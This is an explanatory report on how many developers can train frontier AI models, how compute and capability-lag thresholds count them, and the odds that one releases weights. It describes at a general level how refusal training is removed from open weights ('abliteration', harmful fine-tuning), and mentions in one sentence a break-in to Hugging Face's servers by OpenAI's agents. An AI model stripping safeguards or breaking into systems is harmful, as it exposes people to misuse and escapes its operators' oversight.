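# How many developers can train frontier AI models, and the odds that one of them releases the weights

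## Why the number of capable developers matters

A small number of organizations train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each can keep its model on its own computers and sell access, or publish the model for anyone to download. Publishing has benefits, but the developer permanently gives up control over how the model is used, including for harm. For this reason, some researchers argue that developers should withhold models above a certain level of capability. Such a limit holds only while every developer able to train these models follows it, so the number of able developers, and how quickly it grows, directly affects how long the limit could last.

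The frontier is the capability level of the best models at a given date. A frontier-capable developer is an organization that can train a model at or near that level, though there is no agreed definition of "near".

### What a developer publishes

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. To set them, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake so that the network makes fewer of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to write, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored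 as a file. For the top open models, this file is about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, so it can fit on a portable hard drive.

Most users never handle a model's weights. They use a website or an app, or write software that sends requests to the company through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on machines the company controls, so the company can monitor traffic, refuse requests, close accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once. Anthropic, which offers its Claude models only in this way, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported accounts, CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

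An open-weight release is the publication of a model's weights for anyone to download. Meta did this with Llama 4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did it with its R1 model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper and told CBS News that some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home and do as you please. Some arrangements fall in between. OpenAI, for instance, has let customers fine-tune GPT-5, or train it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, so their models are open-weight but not open-source. This matters less for questions of control than it might seem, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and change it.

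Licence terms do little to limit how people use downloaded models. Meta's licence forbade military use, yet reports have alleged that Chinese military researchers used its models anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this episode as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce.

### Why nobody can take it back

A developer cannot delete copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post most open models, can remove a file, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers. But anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model but cannot close an open one. Their view is somewhat more credible because one of the two organizations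 behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own leading models.

Once the weights are released, the developer also loses control of the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. They can fine-tune the model on harmful examples, or find and remove the part of its internal workings that produces refusals, a procedure hobbyists call abliteration. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". Fine-tuning on benign data also sometimes weakens the safeguards unintentionally. If the developer finds a flaw, it can post a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

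Users regularly get past the safeguards on closed models too, but the company can notice and respond. Researchers are also working on safeguards that survive tampering. Removing dangerous material from the data before training can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, and OpenAI reported that even deliberately corrupted versions of its open gpt-oss models stayed below its threshold for high risk. Bengio and colleagues still consider it uncertain how well these methods work in the real world.

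Running the largest models also takes a lot of hardware, so Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. However, running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI computing) to train, but only a few to run.

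Supporters of open weights accept that a release cannot be undone. On 24 July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, asked American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. In their joint statement, which Xinhua summarized in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that openness increases competition, lets users keep their data to themselves, and gives defenders tools as good as their attackers'. That summer, for example, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, after the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,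 replied to the statement that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier.

### How people measure the effort of training

Working out who else could produce such a file requires a measure of what it takes, and the usual one is training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. (FLOPS, or FLOP per second, is a speed.) A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need roughly 3,000 years to perform 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros, and 10,000 such chips working together would need about four months. Governments have begun to write these quantities into rules. Export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would cover models trained with 10^26 FLOP, alongside other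 criteria such as size and leaderboard rank, as Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

Developers use compute in stages that differ greatly in scale. The first, pre-training, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, runs for weeks or months, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Post-training then refines the base model for particular uses, either by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones (reinforcement learning). Post-training needs much less compute but a good deal more human labour. According to Bengio and colleagues, a growing share of the recent improvement in models has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

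Pre-training and post-training also have different bottlenecks. In late 2026 Chinese developers faced new American limits on the computing power they could rent abroad, while American companies were trying to stop them from training on the outputs of American models. In *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that losing the outputs would hurt sooner, because it affects post-training and hence the updates between major versions. Limits on computing power would hit the big pre-training runs behind flagship models. Open release also complicates any count of developers, because an organization that could never have afforded to pre-train a strong model can do the cheaper post-training on one that someone else has published.

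### Weakest links and best shots

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. The textbook treatment assumes that contributions add up, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew attention to cases in which they don't. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level that everybody gets. If each farmer along a river maintains his own stretch of embankment, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. With a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets the level. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, patients take the best one, and the weaker candidates add nothing.

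Keeping a dangerous capability out of public circulation is a weakest-link good. If eleven developers have models with that capability and ten keep their weights private, the eleventh can still make it public by releasing its own. Making a model publicly available is a best-shot good, because one strong release supplies everyone.

The distinction between weakest-link and best-shot goods affects people's behavior as well as the outcome. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction that free riding (enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it) should be rarest for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot ones. Their experiments strongly confirmed it. A farmer who neglects his part of a flood bank floods his own land as well as his neighbors', whereas a laboratory that gives up on a vaccine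 can still use one developed elsewhere.

This result supports restraint on release only in part, because it assumes that everyone wants the good in question, and many of those who publish weights think openness is the good. Restraint also depends on what each developer expects of the others. A farmer who is sure that the bank upstream will fail has little reason to raise his own. Similarly, a developer who is sure that a rival will publish gains nothing by withholding its own weights and loses the benefits of openness. The more developers there are, the harder it is for any of them to be confident that all the others will hold back. Barnett makes the same point about states, arguing that coordination becomes harder if AI development spreads to more countries because there are more actors to satisfy.

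A holdout is an actor that refuses to join or keep a shared restraint, and a defection is a release that breaks the restraint. These terms come from the study of agreements and could mislead, because no binding international ban on open-weight release exists. Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus in 2025 on how to govern such models. In November 2026, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. China's export controls were a national draft, open for public comment until 15 November, and the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI is voluntary. "Defection" therefore means breaking a restraint that somebody has proposed or that companies have adopted by choice, and a developer who defects may not be breaking any law.

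### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about the number of developers runs as follows.

1. One release is enough. After one developer publishes a model with a given capability, the others can no longer keep that capability out of circulation by holding theirs back.
2. Each capable developer decides for itself whether to publish.
3. Each has some chance of publishing.
4. The number of capable developers is growing.

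If all four hold, and each developer's chance of releasing its weights does not shrink as the number of developers grows, a release becomes more likely with each added developer. If ten developers each had an independent one-in-ten chance of releasing their weights, the chance of at least one release would be about 65 per cent. With twenty developers, it would be about 88 per cent.

Published weights cannot be recalled, so one release is enough to defeat the other developers' restraint, but how much harm follows is a separate question. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something comparable. In his model, sophisticated adversaries can steal weights or train on a rival's outputs, while defenders, such as the many people who maintain ordinary software, mostly cannot. He assumes, without measuring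 it, that adversaries find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43, so restriction leaves attackers better equipped than defenders for a while. Opportunistic misusers, a third group, have hardly any other route, so an open release gives them almost the whole capability at once. Each of the four release policies he compares, from tightly controlled access to nearly unrestricted publication, comes out best under some of the inputs he tries. His argument bears on whether restraint is worth keeping, but it does not dispute that one release is enough to end it, since he counts a competitor's release among the substitutes. Restraint that eventually fails can also have been worthwhile if defenders used the time to prepare.

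Developers now largely decide for themselves whether to release weights. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish the kind of model that another holds back as too dangerous. But these decisions can still be related, because companies react to the same incidents and competitors, and a government can decide for every developer in its territory. China's draft controls might partly do this for the release of Chinese weights abroad.

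Many developers do publish their weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all done so, OpenAI in August 2025 for the first time since 2019. We can't tell from these releases how any of them would treat a model that it believed could cause a catastrophe. Policies also change. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek announced plans for criteria that would restrict public access to its flagship models, as The News International reported in *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026). This is a modest step, but DeepSeek is one of the companies that did most to make open release normal.

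Growth in the number of developers is the most contestable of the four. Better algorithms support it by cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, by between 3 and 60 times a year on the estimates that Barnett collects, though so wide a range shows how uncertain the rate is. Tighter access to chips can work against it. The American rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November 2026, and a person familiar with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, told VOA that the gap between its major releases could stretch from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Also, if the leaders' spending rises faster than the cost of matching them falls, fewer organizations will be able to keep up with the best models, even while more become able to build what was the best model a year or two before.

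## What counts as frontier-capable

Which developers count as frontier-capable, and how fast their number is growing, depend on the test used. An absolute threshold is fixed, usually at an amount of training compute such as 10^25 FLOP. A frontier-relative threshold sits at a set distance from the best or largest current model, so it rises whenever the leaders scale up. Researchers can also ignore compute, test what models can do, and express the gap between them in months.

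### Fixed compute lines

Compute is a convenient threshold for lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In its last days, the Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also use 10^26 FLOP. California also counts compute used for later fine-tuning.

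The choice of compute threshold greatly changes the count. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) reported about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and only two above 10^26.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Barnett, want a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The researchers set the ban low on purpose, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability takes and they think a limit set too high would do enormous damage. The treaty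 would also restrict some research, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs. The ban would cover models that were somewhat behind the best in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Lines that move with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also count the models trained with more than 10 per cent of the compute used in the largest training run to date. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a large public database of AI models, uses the same cut-off to define which models are near the largest run.

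A developer has to keep scaling up to stay above a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute. According to Epoch AI's trend, the compute of the largest run rises about 4.6-fold a year, or roughly tenfold in a year and a half. A developer that trained the world's largest model and then stopped scaling up would therefore fall below the threshold after about a year and a half, even though its model would be as capable and its staff as knowledgeable as before.

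The number of developers near the top also depends on how concentrated the compute is. Kumar and Manning point out that if the largest run takes half of the compute that goes into a year's released models, at most two developers can have trained at that scale, compared with at most twenty if it takes 5 per cent.

The number of developers past a fixed compute threshold grows with each newcomer. When the threshold rises with the largest training run, some developers drop out as others enter, so the number can stay flat or shrink while the industry expands. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but a steady 14 to 16 a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. These are counts of models, and one developer can account for several.

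The number of organizations that have ever crossed the fixed line cannot fall, but the number still able to cross it can, because companies can collapse or lose their teams. Inflection, which Kumar and Manning list among the newcomers at the frontier, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Their know-how moved with them, though, and any weights a failed company has published stay in circulation.

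### Capability as a lag in months

Epoch AI combines AI models' scores on many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it used the index to estimate how far the best open-weight model trails the best model of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date. To judge significance, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index. If the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up.

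Open models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure uses a lenient standard, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's central estimate has to beat the older leader's. Epoch AI had earlier found a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025. The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models.

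The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyberattack skills alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older than V4-Pro. AISI also ran the models on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

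AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It is more confident in the results from the short tasks than in those from the simulated networks, of which it has only a few. It also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the big jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

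Later estimates of the lag vary more. In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, put it at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives longer lags in particular fields, with open models about seven months behind in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September) and six to seven months behind in cyber skills (October). The cyber figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares the top open model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed ones.

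Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, gives a lag of up to nine months, which is a guess at what tighter limits on chips and on training from rivals' outputs might do. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model took 93 days to match an American one. That figure rests on a little-known index, so it deserves less weight than Epoch AI's or AISI's.

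An open model can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 reached a score of 51 3.4 months after a closed model did, but by then the best closed model scored 60. The measured lag also depends on the test. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of the test. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models slipped slightly further behind on the added benchmarks, which fits Epoch AI's suspicion about public tests. A reasonable estimate of the lag in late 2026 is about four months on broad public benchmarks and six or seven on cyber tasks.

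None of these figures measures how many developers can train frontier models. The lag would lengthen if Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek all stopped releasing weights, even though the number of capable developers would stay the same. To count capable developers this way, researchers would have to apply the method to every developer's best model, open or closed, and pick a cut-off, such as a lag of six months.

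### Where the definitions disagree

The table compares six models against two compute tests, using Epoch AI's estimates. The baseline for the relative test is xAI's Grok 4, which has the largest training compute of the six. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative because their developers have not published them.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Above 10^25? | At least a tenth of Grok 4's compute? |
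|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 | No | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3.2 falls below both compute thresholds, yet it scored within a point of Grok 4, which had used perhaps 120 times as much compute. That difference is well inside the index's margin of error. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which AISI placed five months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks, is also just under the European threshold, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If these estimates are right, a list of developers with models above 10^25 FLOP would still have left out DeepSeek in the spring of 2026. GPT-4 is well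 above the European threshold but scores 20 points below DeepSeek-V3.2, which used a fifth of the compute.

Post-training accounts for some of these mismatches. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, and the May 2025 version of R1 scored nine points higher than V3 with about a fifth more compute. Epoch AI counts the two as one model in its forecasts because variants are numerous and hard to track, though it accepts that some are significant in their own right. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot put it through large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and changed some of its internal layers. California's rule adds later training to a model's total compute, but it would cover such work only if that pushed the total over 10^26 FLOP.

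A model's capability also depends on how much compute the user uses to run it. Lyptus Research tested GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, on cyber tasks with a limit of two million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per task. It could handle tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. A training-compute threshold can't capture this difference, and capability tests can miss it if the token limit is too low. AISI checked for this by raising its limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million on a larger set of tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before. Cheap open models also let users buy more attempts. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

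A narrow model can be dangerous in one field while far from the general frontier. A model trained on genetic sequences, for example, might help design a pathogen but be useless at everything a general index measures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, partly accounted for this. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 would also cover such models, but the lag figures for general models would not.

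General models are uneven too. The British and American institutes jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, did better but was still uneven. A benchmark table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights, shows K3.1 Pro scoring 65.7 on a coding test, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 74.7 against Opus 5.5's 91.0. Moonshot is therefore frontier-capable on the coding test but arguably not on the attack test.

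Compute still has advantages as a measure. It predicts capability fairly well across large differences in scale, and inspectors could in principle verify it, because frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips. Capability tests can only be run after training, and developers can tune their models to them. But outsiders often don't have the compute figures. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2, all of which were at or near the frontier in late 2025.

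### Matching the definition to the worry

If the worry is a specific dangerous capability, the count should use a fixed level of that capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models in cyber capability by half a year or more, but that lag doesn't protect users who haven't received the fixes.

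A reasonable objection is that a contest between attackers and defenders depends partly on who has the better model. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed systems. But some defences, such as vaccines against a new pathogen, could take longer to prepare than the lag allows. The lag therefore helps in judging how much warning defenders get, while the fixed level determines who could do the damage.

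If the worry is losing a competitive lead, the count should be relative to the leading models. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead has little reason to care how many foreign developers can match a two-year-old model. The diffusion framework had this aim but used a fixed threshold, so over time it would have covered more and more models that were nowhere near the lead. The European Act carries the opposite risk, that models will stop being covered while they are still dangerous. Epoch AI notes that regulators who use a fixed threshold will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold, and the EU's AI Office can move it in either direction. If the office raises it only to limit its workload, developers will no longer have to meet the Act's duties for models the office once regarded as risky, even though those models are no safer.

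For a shared limit on releases, the fixed level matters most. It should be set by measured capability, with compute as a rough screen for finding developers who might have reached it. A low screen such as MIRI's would include many harmless models, while one at 10^26 FLOP would have missed DeepSeek. The relative count is still useful when a dangerous capability first appears, because only the few developers at the very front can release it then. The lag gives a rough idea of how long it takes before a developer that publishes its weights joins them. After that, the number of developers who could release the capability keeps growing, even if the number at the frontier never changes.

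## How many organizations and states have trained such models

Nobody keeps a register of the organizations that can train frontier models, so they have to be inferred from the models that developers announce. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) listed 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. They wrote that it would also be useful to identify the organizations capable of building such models, but they did not attempt it. Epoch AI's list is the best public source for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

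### The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI examined every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough hardware (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and checked other developers more briefly. It also looked at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. To find lesser-known developers, it searched common benchmarks for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three already known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP in training (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese developers it also used two Chinese rankings and a lower cutoff, examining every model that outscored those known to be just under 10^25 FLOP.

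The search found 33 models, counting variants of one base model once. The most recent, such as Claude Opus 4 and Google's video generator Veo 3, date from May 2025, so the list does not cover the year and a half since.

The evidence behind the entries varies a lot. Nine have what Epoch AI calls high-precision estimates, mostly because the developer disclosed either the model's size and the amount of training data, or the chips used and the training time. Inflection announced its figure directly. Another fourteen estimates are low-precision and ten are speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no number. They are on the list because their performance and the amount of hardware their developers own or rent make a smaller training run unlikely.

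For seven of the low-precision entries, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI inferred the compute mainly from test scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knew. It then used each curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score, and took the median across benchmarks. Training becomes more efficient over time, so it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

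Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out each model of known compute in turn and estimating its compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, was 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly above the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out, either because the range of its estimate crosses 10^25 or because the developer disclosed too little. They include the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance.

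### Twelve developers in four countries

The following table counts the list's 33 entries by developer. The last column shows each developer's largest model for which the list has a figure.

| Developer | Country | Models | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) |
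| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2) |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| Z.ai | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
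| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |

Seven of the twelve developers are American, and they trained 26 of the 33 models. Errors in the benchmark method affect the count of developers less than the count of models, because OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly over the threshold whatever the correct figure for GPT-4o. Inflection, Huawei and Aramco are less certain to qualify, since the estimates for their models are within about 10 per cent of 10^25. Saudi Arabia is one of the four countries only because of one low-precision estimate for the model from Aramco, its national oil company.

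The number of countries also depends on whether Google DeepMind, which is based in London, counts as British. Rahman and colleagues treated it as British until it merged with Google's American AI team in April 2023, and as multinational afterwards. Counting Britain would bring the total to five.

Many more organizations and states have trained models above a lower compute threshold. By the spring of 2024, Rahman and colleagues had found 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The models came from 18 countries, with 43 from the United States and 19 from China. Companies built 71 of the 81 on their own, and government institutions built two.

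If only the best model in the world at a given date counts, the United States is the only country that qualifies. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the top two models on the index in November 2026 were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

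### Entrants and departures since mid-2025

The likely additions to the list are all Chinese. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a table accompanying an analysis of GPT-4's long lead. DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls just short of the threshold (see the previous section). The table has no compute figure for most of the important 2026 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max.

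Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably qualifies as a frontier model as well. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights). The Wire China (2026) reports that within a day K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for web-interface coding, the first Chinese model to do so. Moonshot acknowledges in its own announcement (Kimi, 2026) that K3 trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

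The announcement doesn't give K3's training compute, but a rough estimate is possible. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of the network consists of 896 separate blocks, and each token passes through only about 16 of them. The arithmetic therefore depends on the parameters that each token activates, which number 104 billion according to *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report. A standard rule of thumb for pre-training is:

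compute ≈ 6 × activated parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per activated parameter for each token: two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the weights. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2, K3's predecessor, had 32 billion activated parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same number of tokens, the same calculation gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

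K3 would therefore have needed only about 16 trillion tokens, 3 per cent more than K2, to reach 10^25 in pre-training. Post-training would raise the total. Epoch AI's estimate for K2 Thinking, a version of K2 with further training, is about 40 per cent higher than the rule's figure for K2, and a similar addition would put K3 at around 1.4 × 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would have taken some 160 trillion tokens, which seems very unlikely. Estimating K3's compute from its test scores could easily give too high a figure, since Moonshot says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much capability from its compute as K2 did.

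Other Chinese candidates have published less. *Models Table*, a public index of more than 700 language models, lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro at one trillion parameters, but the calculation requires the number of activated parameters and the number of tokens. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

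Z.ai was already over the threshold because of GLM-4, which was released in January 2024 and trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its GLM-4.7, released almost two years later, took only about a third as much compute. A developer can therefore stay on such a list because of an old model, even if its newer models use less compute.

Inflection, which lost its team to Microsoft, is the clearest case of a developer leaving the group. It had barely crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and counting its second model, Inflection-2.5, is generous. The company said that Inflection-2.5 took 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI raised the estimate to 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2.

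Other organizations didn't collapse but dropped off the list because they didn't keep scaling up. Hugging Face was among the five organizations with the most models above 10^23 FLOP when Rahman and colleagues counted, and it has none among the 33. The largest downloadable model at that time was Falcon-180B, from the United Arab Emirates, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and no later Falcon model has made the list. Newer state-backed projects in smaller countries are mostly below the threshold too. South Korea's A.X K2 is probably one of them, as *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives its budget as 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days.

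Removing Inflection and adding Alibaba and Moonshot gives 13 developers at 10^25 in late 2026: six American, five Chinese, one French and one Saudi. The count falls to ten if the figures for Aramco, Huawei and Alibaba are all slightly too high, and rises to 16 if DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Meituan have all crossed that threshold. China's share has grown under almost any of these assumptions, while the number of countries has stayed at three or four.

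### The line at 10^26 FLOP

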